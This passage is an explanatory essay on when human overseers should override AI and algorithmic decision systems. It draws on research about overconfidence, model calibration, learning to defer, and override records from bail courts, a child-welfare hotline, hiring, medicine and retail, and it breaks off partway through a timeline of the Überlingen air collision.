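Most experiments on overconfidence use students or online volunteers, but professional experience doesn't seem to eliminate it. Tetlock's hedgehogs made especially bad long-term forecasts in their own subject, and Kahneman stayed confident in his assessments of officer candidates even after learning how little they predicted. *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration* (Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, 2019) cites research suggesting that trained experts can be even worse than inexperienced people at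 judging what they know.

### The Dunning-Kruger effect

The Dunning-Kruger effect is the finding that the least skilled people overestimate themselves the most. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026) reports that in Justin Kruger and David Dunning's original 1999 experiments, the lowest-scoring quarter of students placed themselves at the 62nd percentile on average, about 50 points too high. If unskilled people really have less insight into their ability, the overseers who do the most harm by overriding an AI system are also the least likely to realise it.

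Critics reply that the same pattern could appear even if skill had nothing to do with self-knowledge. If everyone guessed that they were at the 65th percentile, whatever their ability, the bottom quarter, whose average percentile is 12.5, would overestimate themselves by 52.5 points, while the top quarter would underestimate themselves by 22.5. Luck adds to the pattern. Some people land in the bottom quarter because they had a bad day, so an estimate that fits their usual ability looks far too high.

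Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, cite two later studies that replicated the effect with large samples. They also fitted a statistical model, designed to reduce this problem, to data from 3,543 people who had solved logic problems without help. People's estimates followed their skill only weakly, and this weak link and general optimism were together enough to produce the effect. But the model treats the link as equally weak for everyone in the group, so it can't show that unskilled people have less insight than skilled ones. Whichever side is right, people's opinions of their own ability are a poor guide to it, so an agency should choose its overseers by testing them.

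### When people hand work to an AI

Fügener and colleagues tested whether people know when to let a machine take over. They asked people recruited online to label 100 photographs, choosing from ten labels for each. Some participants could hand any photograph to an AI image classifier, and knew how accurate it was overall. They had to decide before seeing its answer, so they were delegating rather than overriding, but both decisions depend on people knowing when they are likely to be wrong.

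The researchers also tried the reverse, in which a photograph went to a person if the AI's estimated chance of being right was below 71.7%, people's average accuracy. The researchers calculated these results afterwards by combining the AI's answers with those of people who had labelled every photograph.

| Who labelled the photographs | Right answers |
| --- | --- |
| People alone | 71.7% |
| AI alone | 77.0% |
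| People who could hand photographs to the AI | 74.0% |
| AI that handed photographs to people | 87.0% |
| Either one, if someone always knew which was right | 89.9% |

People who could delegate photographs to the AI did worse than they would have by delegating all of them. When the AI could delegate photographs to people, its results improved, even though those people were on average less accurate than the AI. Only 3 of the 146 people paired with it made the results worse than the AI's own.

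Distrust of the AI doesn't explain this. In a second experiment, people rated their certainty from 1 to 4 and consistently handed over the photographs they felt least sure about. Their certainty was informative, since they were right on 43% of the photographs they kept at the lowest rating and 87% at the highest. But although they could recognize easy photographs, they couldn't tell hard ones from very hard ones. Among photographs that fewer than 70% of people could label correctly, average certainty had no measurable relation to how hard the photograph was.

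Fügener and colleagues then taught some participants to keep only the photographs they felt certain about. These participants handed over 34% of the photographs to the AI instead of 13%, but their accuracy rose only from 74.8% to 76.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. When software enforced the rule, accuracy reached 77.5%, about the same as the AI alone. The rule couldn't do much better because it depended on people's own ratings of how certain they were, and some may have claimed to be certain just to keep a photograph.

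Shared mistakes also limited the gain. People and the AI were both wrong on 10.1% of the photographs, compared with the 6.5% expected if their errors were independent. When people handed over a hard photograph, it was therefore often hard for the AI too.

### Whether working with AI distorts self-assessment

Fernandes and colleagues gave people 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test. In the second of two experiments, one group had to consult ChatGPT on every problem and the other worked alone. The researchers promised both groups a small bonus for estimating their own scores accurately.

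| | With ChatGPT | Without AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average score out of 20 | 13.3 | 9.7 |
| Average estimate of own score | 17.1 | 13.6 |
| Overestimate | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| Metacognitive sensitivity (AUC) | 0.62 | 0.61 |

People who worked alone overestimated themselves as much as people who used AI, and their confidence was just as weak a sign of which answers were right. This comparison doesn't support the title of Aalto University's announcement of the results, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*. AI users did look more biased in the first experiment, but the researchers compared them with people from an earlier study.

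The figures look worse for AI if you count mistakes. People using ChatGPT thought they had made about three mistakes but had made nearly seven, while people without it thought they had made about six but had made ten. Both groups underestimated their mistakes by about four, but that was a larger share of the AI users' mistakes. This could matter to an overseer deciding whether work needs another check.

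AI advice seems to make people more confident. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) asked 300 people to plan events such as a camping trip, and randomly chose who would receive AI advice. The researchers had removed a key step from each piece of advice. People who received the advice became more confident in both the AI and themselves. Those who chose to rely on it wrote more detailed plans, but they didn't check the advice thoroughly and missed important information.

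*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) suggests that using AI can make it harder for people to judge their own ability. A novice's essay usually shows their inexperience, so they can learn something about their ability by looking at their own work. With AI, the same novice can produce an essay that looks like an expert's, and they lose this clue. A caseworker who writes a fluent justification for an override with AI help may take its fluency as a sign that they understood the case.

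Accuracy can rise along with confidence, though, so higher confidence isn't always a distortion. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with access to language models were more confident than novices without it, but also better calibrated. Both groups were still badly overconfident. When they said they were 100% sure, novices with access scored about 45% on average, compared with 35% for those without.

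The effects of long-term AI use are less clear. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) reports small to moderate declines in self-monitoring among people who routinely leave work to AI and seldom evaluate themselves. But people who already monitor themselves poorly may leave the most work to AI, so AI use may not be the cause.

### Whether feedback or training helps

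Telling people how they are doing may not be enough to teach them their limits. In another experiment, Fügener and colleagues showed participants their own answer, the AI's answer and the correct one after every photograph. These participants got 54.4% right, compared with 53.4% for people who received no feedback, and delegated at almost the same rate. Both groups did much worse than earlier participants, so they may have been paying less attention, and 100 photographs gave them little time to learn. The researchers also cite earlier work in which training only slightly improved people's knowledge of their own limits.

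Some exercises seem to help people judge how well they understand something. *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides, 2026) tested three ways of learning with a language model on 85 people. Those who wrote explanations for their future selves had the closest match between what they thought they understood and what they did understand, but this method was also more work. A hospital might reasonably ask this of trainees, but an overseer with a minute per case couldn't do it every time.

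Technical knowledge of AI may not help people judge their own performance either. In both experiments by Fernandes and colleagues, AI users who reported more technical knowledge overestimated their scores more, although the relationship was weak.

### How well AI systems' confidence matches their accuracy

AI models can also give confidence estimates, and many of them are overconfident too. Michael and colleagues tested 11 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, on six sets of questions. The models' average confidence was 88%, but they were right 79% of the time. They also showed the hard-easy effect. For guesses of someone's age at death to within a year, they gave a 34% chance of being right, but the true chance was about 10%. Across all the life-expectancy questions, models that reason at length before answering were well calibrated on average, while ordinary chat models were overconfident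 by about 14 percentage points.

More recent models differ widely in how well their confidence matches their accuracy. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, a September 2026 audit, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a stated confidence of about 98% but was right about 82% of the time. Nearly all its confidence ratings fell between 90% and 100%, so they give an overseer little help in identifying which answers are more likely to be wrong. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated, or mildly overconfident when the evidence it needed was buried, and its ratings covered more of the scale.

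ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions, including some that nobody could answer without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Five of the models had worse Brier scores than someone who picked answers at random and always claimed a 25% chance of being right. The two best models scored 0.103, and the one human volunteer, who had a minute per question and internet access, scored 0.105.

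The volunteer did this with only 70.5% of answers right, compared with 82.7% for the more accurate of those two models, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. A person or model that is right with probability a and always states a as its confidence has a Brier score of a(1 − a), which would be 0.208 for the volunteer and 0.143 for Gemini. The volunteer improved on that score by about 0.10, and Gemini by only 0.04, by being more confident in some answers than in others. One volunteer is weak evidence, but the comparison shows how a more accurate model can be worse at indicating which of its answers to doubt.

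A model's stated confidence may also be less reliable than other signals within the model. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) tested models that got only 16% to 29% of a hard set of questions right. Their stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy, and 25 to 60 points above the confidence implied by the probabilities they gave to possible answers. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that this is to be expected, because a language model's statement of confidence is just more text, based on how people express confidence rather than on how often the model is right. The audits of newer models suggest that this is too pessimistic for the best of them, but an institution should still test a model's confidence on the institution's own cases before telling staff to rely on it.

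### Four advisers with the same accuracy

Li and Steyvers tested how much an adviser's metacognitive sensitivity matters. They showed 110 people short animations of coloured dots and asked which colour was most common. After answering, participants saw an AI's answer and its confidence, and could change their own answers. Each person worked with one of five AI advisers for 100 rounds. Four of the advisers were right 66% of the time and differed only in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones.

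| Adviser's accuracy | Adviser's AUC | People's accuracy before advice | People's accuracy after advice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% |

With the first adviser, people did about as well as they would have by copying it. With the fourth, they did 12 points better than the adviser and 25 points better than they had alone. The fifth adviser was less accurate than the others but as useful as the best of them, because people could tell when to ignore it.

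People do best by following the adviser whenever its chance of being right, given its stated confidence, is higher than their own. If they could always tell from its confidence whether it was right, they could reach an accuracy of a + (1 − a)h, where a is the adviser's accuracy and h is their own. For the fourth adviser that is about 84%, so people achieved most of the possible gain. They saw the correct answer after every round, which probably helped them learn how far to trust the adviser's confidence, but the experiment had no comparison group without feedback.

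This result doesn't help an overseer who has no skill at the task. Li and Steyvers show that someone who is only guessing should always follow the adviser, even when its confidence is low, because their own answer would be no better. They could still pass the doubtful cases to someone with the skill to judge them.

### Learning to defer

Developers can also build this kind of sorting into the system. In an approach called learning to defer, they train a system to decide some cases itself and hand the rest to a person. They need past cases for which they know both the right answer and what the person decided. From these, the system learns to estimate two things about each new case, its own chance of being right and the person's. It hands over the case if

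person's chance of being right − cost of asking > system's chance of being right.

Asking a person takes their time, so a case goes to them only if they are sufficiently more likely than the system to be right. Suppose a hospital sets the minimum difference at 5 percentage points. If the system has a 70% chance of reading a scan correctly and the radiologist has an 85% chance, the scan goes to the radiologist. If the system's chance is 82%, it decides by itself, because the difference is only 3 points.

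The AI that sorted photographs used a simpler version of this rule, which left out the cost and used people's average accuracy instead of an estimate for each photograph. A trained system could learn that radiologists are good at spotting fractures but weaker at another task. It would need many records, and in settings such as bail those records are incomplete.

The main weakness is that both estimates come from past cases. Suppose the hospital buys a new scanner whose images look different. The system might still report a 95% chance of being right when it is right only 60% of the time. A radiologist who is right 80% of the time would do better, but the system keeps the scans because its estimate for itself is higher, so no person sees the errors it is most confident about.

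Harder cases don't always cause this failure. When Fügener and colleagues lowered the resolution of their photographs, the AI's accuracy fell from 77% to 54%, while people working alone got 48% right. With the best cut-off, handing the low-scoring photographs to people still raised accuracy to about 63%. But the photographs still showed familiar things. Poor resolution may lower an AI's confidence along with its accuracy, but the AI may remain confident when it misjudges a sharp picture of something it has never seen.

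A hospital could protect itself by sending radiologists a random sample of the scans the system did not refer to them. It could also use separate software to flag images unlike those in the training data, regardless of the system's confidence.

### Whose limits the overseer should think about

Some people conclude from the evidence on overconfidence that overseers who know their own limits should defer more. Others reply that the person and the system work as a team, so self-knowledge includes knowing the system's limits, and that this knowledge justifies stepping in where the system is weak.

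Both arguments fit the rule that overseers should replace a decision only if they are more likely to be right than the system. Humility lowers overseers' estimates of their own accuracy, while learning about the system's weaknesses lowers their estimates of its accuracy. A radiologist who knows that the system has never seen images from the new scanner has a reason to intervene, even without great confidence in their own reading. If the new images also confuse the radiologist, so that both are right about 60% of the time, neither should overrule the other. The radiologist should then delay the decision and order another test, if the patient can wait.

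The two sides disagree about how well people can recognise a system's mistakes. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, re-examined a 2022 experiment in which people who talked to a language model did better than either people or the model alone. They found signs that some of this improvement may have come from people answering when they knew the answer and deferring to the model otherwise, which takes knowledge of the subject but no skill at catching the model's errors.

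The benefit of this strategy shrinks as models improve. If someone knows the answer for certain in 20% of cases, and the model is right in 75% of those cases, the person can raise overall accuracy by 5 percentage points. If the model is right in 95% of them, the person can raise it by only 1 point.

Recchia and colleagues tested simple aids for people judging a model's answers in two studies, and neither gave an overall advantage. In the first study, the questions were too hard for most participants to answer from their own knowledge. Showing them arguments for both possible answers helped when the model was wrong, but not overall. In the second, people became more confident in the model's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong.

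This favours deference when the overseer has only a general sense that the system might be mistaken. It is a much weaker reason to defer when the overseer relies on a documented weakness, such as a tendency, shown in tests, to misread scans of children. An institution could keep a list of such weaknesses and let overseers intervene when one applies, so that they don't have to discover the weaknesses themselves.

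### Doubting one's own doubt

Overseers who defer to a system because they distrust their own judgement are still relying on that judgement. They have judged that the system is more reliable than they are and that nothing about this case is unusual. If they doubt their judgement in general, they should doubt this too. Deciding when to trust their doubts then takes a further judgement, which is no safer. General self-doubt therefore can't justify always deferring or always intervening.

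In practice the regress can stop, because some of these judgements are much easier to check than others. It is hard to judge whether a particular defendant is dangerous, but someone else can find out by counting whether the system has been right more often than the overseer about similar defendants. Whoever sets a default also relies on judgement, but they can test it against 1,000 past cases, while the overseer has only the case at hand.

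A default stops the regress only if it doesn't depend on the overseer's confidence. The rule that software enforced in the photograph experiment did depend on it, since people still had to say how certain they were. A rule that allows an override when the file has the wrong date of birth avoids the problem, because a colleague can check the file.

An agency can also test whether its overseers' confidence predicts their accuracy by asking them to mark each override as "certain" or "fairly sure" and later counting how many in each group were right. If overseers were right 90% of the time when certain and 55% of the time when fairly sure, the agency could let the "certain" overrides take effect at once and send the others to a colleague. If both groups were right equally often, the overseers' confidence would not help identify which overrides were correct, and the agency should stop asking about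 it.

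## Records of overrides in courts, child welfare, hiring and business

An organization can judge its overseers' overrides only if it knows how the cases turned out. But a court can't see what jailed defendants would have done if released, and a manager who rejects an applicant never sees how well that applicant would have done the job.

### The missing outcomes

A researcher who fills the gap by assuming that jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with the same score is also assuming that the judge knew nothing useful beyond the score. Suppose 100 defendants have the same score, and a judge jails 10 of them for threatening witnesses. If the judge is right to worry, those 10 are riskier than the 90 who were released, and treating them as equally risky gives the judge no credit for noticing the threats. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review the research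 on risk tools in criminal courts and call this the selective labels problem.

The result can depend entirely on what is assumed about the missing outcomes. In the mid-Atlantic city whose bail courts Angelova and colleagues studied, 17% of defendants stayed in jail until their cases ended. The share of judges who did worse than the algorithm is 98% if none of these defendants would have missed court or been arrested again, and zero if all of them would have.

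### Scoring judges against the algorithm

Angelova and colleagues got round this problem by using the court's rota. Judges work in shifts, so chance largely determines which judge hears a defendant, and judges on similar shifts see similar people. Some judges release almost everyone below a certain risk score, so hardly any outcomes are missing for those judges.

For example, the algorithm recommended releasing 84.5% of defendants. For each of the 62 judges, the researchers plotted the share of this group that the judge released against the share of those released who went on to miss court or be arrested. They drew a straight line through the points and extended it to where a judge would release the whole group. The misconduct rate there was 13.8%, which is their estimate of the rate if the court had always followed the algorithm.

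They then repeated this with other cut-offs to compare each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. A judge who releases 84.5% of defendants and sees 16% of them commit misconduct does 2.2 percentage points worse than the algorithm. This method doesn't penalise judges for being lenient or strict. A judge who ranks defendants exactly as the algorithm does but releases more of them will have the same misconduct rate as the algorithm at that higher release rate.

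The data covered 37,855 cases from October 2016 to March 2020. Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain. After allowing for chance, the researchers estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. On average, the defendants' misconduct rate was 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges' decisions than it would have been under the algorithm's. About 69% of the judges would have done better by choosing at random whom to release, though that estimate has a wide margin of error.

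These are percentages of judges, so they don't mean that 90% of overrides were mistakes. A judge can make many good overrides and still lose more from the bad ones than they gain from the good ones.

The estimated misconduct rates make the comparison with random choice more plausible. If the court had released everyone, an estimated 14.7% would have committed misconduct, compared with 15.9% of the people the judges actually released. These figures imply that only about 9% of the jailed defendants would have committed misconduct. Given the margin of error on the 14.7%, the rate among jailed defendants could be about 20%, so it isn't certain that the judges jailed safer people than they released. But there is little sign that they jailed much riskier ones.

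The result depends on extending the line beyond what most judges did. When the researchers extended it only as far as the most lenient judge and allowed for the best and worst outcomes among the remaining defendants, at least 87% of the judges still did worse than the algorithm. They got similar results when they counted only missed hearings or only new arrests, so the judges don't seem to have been accepting more of one to reduce the other.

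### What the better judges did differently

To see what distinguished the better judges, Angelova and colleagues divided all 62 into those who were at least 90% likely to be worse than the algorithm and everyone else. The second group is broader than the 10% who did better, but its misconduct rates were still 1.5 points below the algorithm's on average, while the weaker group's were 3.5 points above.

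The better judges didn't override less often and weren't more experienced. Having a law degree or having worked as a prosecutor made no measurable difference either. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group, but the researchers tested eight characteristics, and there is about a one in three chance that at least one would look this important by luck.

The better and weaker judges treated the facts in the algorithm's score in much the same way but used private information differently. The researchers built a model of each group that predicted its decisions from the algorithm's inputs alone, much as Goldberg had modelled his clinicians. Goldberg's models nearly always outperformed the clinicians they imitated. In this study, the better judges outperformed their model and the weaker judges did worse than theirs, so whatever the judges added to the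 recorded facts improved the first group's decisions and worsened the second's.

Most of this private information was on the same report as the score. Judges usually decided before the hearing, which generally lasted less than five minutes. The weaker judges were more reluctant than the better ones to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact was strongly related to risk. They were more willing to release people charged with violence against an adult, or people for whom a pretrial officer had noted an aggravating factor, even though both facts predicted misconduct. In a survey that 28 of the judges answered, the weaker ones put more weight on race when setting money bail, while the better ones put more weight on mental health, addiction and what the defendant could afford.

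The weaker judges also reacted to unrelated cases. After a hearing for someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, their release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the better judges' rate barely moved. Across all the judges, almost all of the drop was among non-white defendants, and misconduct among the people released didn't measurably decrease.

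Some of the better judges' advantage may come from the conditions they set rather than from better predictions. They were 9 percentage points more likely to order drug or alcohol conditions and 13 points more likely to order supervision, while the weaker judges relied more on money bail. If treatment or supervision prevents misconduct, the better judges reduced the risk as well as estimating it. That would still be a good reason to let them override the algorithm, but a court might get part of the benefit by having the algorithm recommend such conditions.

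### A judge who did better than the algorithm

A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, suggests the opposite. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) studied a judge choosing between cash bail and release on a signature. A tool called the Public Safety Assessment scored each person on their age and criminal history and recommended one or the other. The trial randomised whether the judge saw the recommendation in 1,891 first-arrest cases.

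The judge departed from the tool's recommendation in just over 30% of cases. Seeing the recommendation raised agreement by about 6 percentage points but did not measurably change how often the judge was right.

The tool never decided a case by itself, so the researchers had to estimate how well its decisions would have turned out. When it recommended cash bail and the judge released the person anyway, the outcome showed which of them was right. The outcome was unknown only when the tool recommended release and the judge imposed cash bail, and for those cases the researchers calculated the best and worst results the tool could have had. This worked fairly well because the tool was usually harsher than the judge, so the outcome was known in most disagreements.

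Always following the tool would have led to cash bail for substantially more people who wouldn't have been arrested again, without clearly preventing more new arrests. Llama 3, an open language model from Meta, was also harsher than the judge when the researchers gave it the same facts.

How strongly this favours the judge depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. The data clearly favour the judge if needless cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a release that ends in a new arrest. Below that ratio the evidence is inconclusive, and it doesn't favour the tool at any ratio. The researchers also looked for cases in which the judge should simply have followed the tool. The only such cases involved people with high scores and a warning about violence, and following the tool in those cases would have made very little difference. These are interim results from about 40% of the cases in the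 trial.

### Why both studies can be right

Angelova and colleagues moved the algorithm's cut-off to match each judge's release rate, so they tested whether the judge or the algorithm was better at telling riskier people from safer ones. Ben-Michael and colleagues instead tested the tool with its original cut-off, which matters because a tool can be good at ranking people and still recommend bail for too many of them.

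The figures below are invented to show how both results could hold in a single court. Suppose 25 of every 100 people arrested would be arrested again if released without cash bail.

| Who decides | People given cash bail | Needless cash bail | Released and arrested again | Total errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tool with a strict cut-off | 50 | 32 | 7 | 39 |
| Judge | 20 | 12 | 17 | 29 |
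| Tool with its cut-off moved to match the judge | 20 | 10 | 15 | 25 |

The judge makes fewer errors than the tool as supplied, but would make even fewer by following the tool with a better cut-off. In a court like this, the judge's overrides help because they repeatedly correct the same policy mistake, which officials could correct once by changing the cut-off. The Wisconsin trial doesn't show whether the judge there was only correcting for the cut-off or was also better at telling higher-risk people from lower-risk ones.

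The judge may also have been unusually good. Even in the mid-Atlantic city, about one judge in ten improved on the algorithm, and a trial with one judge can't show how common such judges are. The tools also differed, since the city had developed its own from local cases and updated it several times. A different tool might have been easier to beat.

### The wider record in courts

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find mixed results in research comparing judges with algorithms. They conclude that risk tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions, partly because judges often override them. Kentucky may be an exception, since Albright found that recommendations for leniency raised lenient bail decisions there by 30% to 40% in borderline cases.

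Judges have plenty of room to improve on the tools' predictions. A review of six pretrial tools found that their scores predicted misconduct with an AUC of 0.64 to 0.73, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Most courts still use simple point-scoring formulas instead of machine learning.

More advanced algorithms have looked better in simulations. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues estimated in 2018 that a machine-learning system could have cut crime by up to 24.7%, or the number of people jailed by up to 41.9%, compared with the bail judges they studied. Those judges released people with a 75% risk almost as often as people with a 48% risk. Ashesh Rambachan later used the same data with weaker assumptions about judges' goals, and estimated that at least 20% of the judges made systematic mistakes in predicting risk. Letting an algorithm make the decisions in which judges made such mistakes improved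 results, but letting it make every decision had ambiguous effects.

Overrides in sentencing are harder to evaluate because judges can properly consider more than risk. In Virginia, Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that age, marriage and employment were linked to more lenient departures from a tool's recommendation. Such departures may reflect concern for a family's income rather than a different view of the risk. They also found that departures meant longer sentences for Black defendants, which no legitimate aim explains.

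### Wrong scores at a child-abuse hotline

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, accidentally tested whether screeners at its child-welfare hotline notice faulty scores. Since August 2016, a tool has given most calls a score from 1 to 20, based on public records about the family. It also flags the calls most likely to end with a child's removal from home, and screeners need a supervisor's approval to turn those calls away.

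For more than a year, a software fault made some scores wrong. It returned zeros for some entries, so a family with a long history could appear to have none. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) later recalculated the scores and compared them with those the screeners had seen.

Screeners investigated 66% of all flagged calls, but only 57% of those that the tool had flagged by mistake. They did even better when scores were too low. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. Investigators then offered services to more than half of the families whose scores should have been higher and to 15% of the others. Judging by these investigations, the screeners had found families who needed help.

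The screeners could do this because they had the call and the county's records, which were still correct. A screener who saw a low score could open the file and find three earlier reports. The screeners had also learned to read those records before the county introduced the tool, and De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether people hired later would do as well. Nothing suggests the screeners realised the software was broken. Like the physicians in the heart-sound study, they corrected individual cases without reporting a fault.

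The result is weaker because the fault wasn't random. The same researchers reanalysed the data in a later paper with the same main title, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022). Among calls with the same correct score, screeners were more likely to investigate when the displayed score was too low than when it was accurate. A low score can't have made them more worried, so these calls were probably more alarming in other ways. The reanalysis also found a slight automation bias in calls involving the flag. It still concludes that screeners overrode the tool appropriately in most cases, and that racial and income disparities were smaller than if the county had followed the tool alone.

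In *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cheng and Chouldechova (2022) found that senior screeners at the same hotline consistently investigated more calls than junior and temporary staff who saw the same scores and similar cases. The senior screeners may have been more cautious rather than more skilled.

Judges in Maryland also received faulty recommendations, because officials sometimes miscalculated the sentence recommended by the state's guidelines. In violent cases, judges gave lighter sentences when the recommendation was mistakenly low, but they tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly high. So people may catch a system's errors in one direction and miss them in the other. An agency that tests its staff only with scores that are too high could badly overestimate how many errors they would notice.

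### Hiring, medicine and retail

Hiring managers face the same problem of missing outcomes as judges. In 2018, Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li studied managers who could overrule the results of a job test. According to a summary by Angelova and colleagues, the managers who most often overruled the test ended up with worse hires overall.

If managers overrode mainly because they had private information, you would expect the opposite: those who overrode most would hire better people. But comparing managers can mislead, because a manager at an unpopular workplace may get weak applicants and hire whoever will come, and so both override more and end up with worse staff. The result is also about managers who override often, so it doesn't show that a rare override based on a specific fact is a mistake.

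The evidence on doctors' departures from written guidelines is similarly mixed. Jason Abaluck and colleagues found that differences in how patients respond to treatment don't justify most departures from the guidelines for atrial fibrillation, a heart-rhythm disorder. But Amy Finkelstein and colleagues found that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less than other patients do. Doctors have good reason to choose well for themselves and their families, so some of those departures may reflect expertise.

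Businesses can often measure the effect of an override on profit directly. Saravanan Kesavan and Tarun Kushwaha (2020) ran a field experiment with merchants in the car industry who could override a data-driven tool. They concluded that organisations should reconsider how much power to give managers to override such tools. Fogliato and colleagues note that the effect of overrides varied with the kind of decision, so removing the power completely could also prevent useful overrides.

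Other studies suggest where overrides might be useful. Shop managers who changed automated stock orders accounted for the cost of handling goods in the shop, which the ordering system left out. An override that looks like a forecasting error may save staff an extra trip to the storeroom. Salespeople who price unusual orders for business customers can also have information about a deal that the pricing system lacks. The firm gains from the override in both cases, but it could gain more by adding handling costs to the ordering system and leaving only the unusual deals to people.

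### What useful overrides have in common

Private information seems necessary for most useful overrides, but it isn't enough. The bail judges all received the same kind of report, and most of them used the extra facts badly. The hotline screeners' information was better in that it often corrected a fact the system had got wrong, such as a missing record, and they could then rely on the system's own logic. A bail judge who notices that a defendant has no telephone has to decide how that affects the risk, and the weaker judges tended to guess wrong.

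Staff can catch a system's errors without seeing the fault that causes them. The screeners never saw that the software was returning zeros, but they could see the records the score was supposed to summarise. If the county had shown them only the score, or a summary produced from the same faulty data, they would have been much less likely to notice anything wrong. An institution that wants its staff to catch errors should therefore give them a source of facts that doesn't pass through the system.

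These records offer less evidence about feedback, because bail judges and screeners get so little of it. Angelova and colleagues suggest regularly telling judges which of the people they released later committed misconduct. This might help judges learn which facts matter, but hearing only about these failures could also lead them to jail more people, as news of an unrelated violent crime did.

Outcomes depend a great deal on who makes the decision. Among judges with the same release rate, misconduct rates differed widely, and the differences lasted. Angelova and colleagues split the cases of 54 judges into an earlier and a later half. After allowing for chance, they found a correlation of 0.64 between the judges' performance in the two halves. If a judge's earlier record predicted a misconduct rate one point above the algorithm's, the later rate was on average 0.69 points above the algorithm's.

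### Giving override rights to people with good records

If some people reliably improve on the system and most don't, an institution could let only those who do override it. Rambachan's result gives this idea some support, since replacing judges' decisions helped where the judges made systematic mistakes but didn't clearly help elsewhere. The bail data show that the idea would be hard to put into practice.

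The judges in the mid-Atlantic city had about 610 cases each over three and a half years and released about 500 of those defendants. The margin of error on one judge's misconduct rate is therefore about 3 percentage points either way, twice the average advantage of the better group. Distinguishing a judge with that average advantage from one who only matches the algorithm would take about 2,300 released defendants, or roughly 15 years at the average caseload. If all 62 judges were exactly as good as the algorithm, one or two would seem to beat it by more than 3 points by chance. Angelova and colleagues warn that their estimates are generally too imprecise to identify how well an individual judge performs.

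A court could still withdraw the right to override from judges whose records are clearly poor and leave the rest alone, which requires less precision than picking out the best. Managers in a bank or a warehouse could be more selective, because one person there may make thousands of decisions a year and the results arrive within weeks.

Keeping records of people's overrides also changes how they behave. If a court counted only visible mistakes, such as crimes committed by people who were released, judges could protect their records by jailing anyone who looked risky. Comparing judges with the algorithm at the same release rate removes most of that temptation, but it requires data from dozens of judges and someone who can analyse it. The records also go out of date. A judge who used to beat the algorithm by noticing signs of addiction may lose that advantage when an update makes the algorithm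 take addiction into account.

People who lose the right to override could still have a chance to earn it back if they keep recording what they would have done. If a judge would have jailed someone whom the court releases on the algorithm's advice, the outcome shows whether the judge or the algorithm was right. Taking away the power to jail against the recommendation therefore produces some of the outcomes that were missing before. It produces no such outcome when the judge would have released someone who stays in jail on the algorithm's recommendation.

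Defendants may fairly object that their freedom would depend on whether the judge on duty was allowed to override the system, though it already depends on the judge. Judges' release rates in the city ranged from just above 70% to over 95%, even though chance largely determined which judge a defendant saw. A stronger objection is that voters or the law gave every judge the same authority, and a statistical estimate with a wide margin of error is a weak reason to take it from some of them. Some laws also limit how far an institution may rely on automated decisions that no person can change.

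The greatest danger is that the only person who sees a decisive fact will have no right to override. A judge with a poor record can still be right that the file describes the wrong man. An institution could reduce this danger by letting everyone stop a decision for a specific reason that a colleague can check, but letting only people with good records replace it. At the hotline, a supervisor already reviews some decisions in this way. In a bail court, someone would have to be available to check the reason within the hour.

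## Accidents, near misses and the loss of skill

A bail judge may be able to get a colleague to check an override within the hour, but pilots and air-defence crews sometimes have less than a minute, and nobody can undo the result. When they get it wrong, investigators often reconstruct the decision almost second by second, so accident reports show in more detail than court records how an override went wrong.

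### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo plane were flying at the same height on crossing paths near Überlingen, in southern Germany. Both carried TCAS, a system that tracks nearby aircraft and warns crews of possible collisions. If the danger becomes urgent, TCAS gives each crew a spoken instruction, called a resolution advisory. The two aircraft's systems coordinate these instructions, so one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend".

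The BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigators, reconstructs the last minute from the flight recorders.

| Seconds before collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic |
| 43 | A controller on the ground starts telling the crew to descend | |
| 36 | The crew starts to descend, and TCAS sounds "climb" | TCAS sounds "descend", and the captain obeys |
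| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction | |
| 22 | | TCAS sounds "increase descent" |
| 13 | | The crew reports its descent, but the controller doesn't hear |
| 8 | TCAS sounds "increase climb", but the crew keeps descending | |

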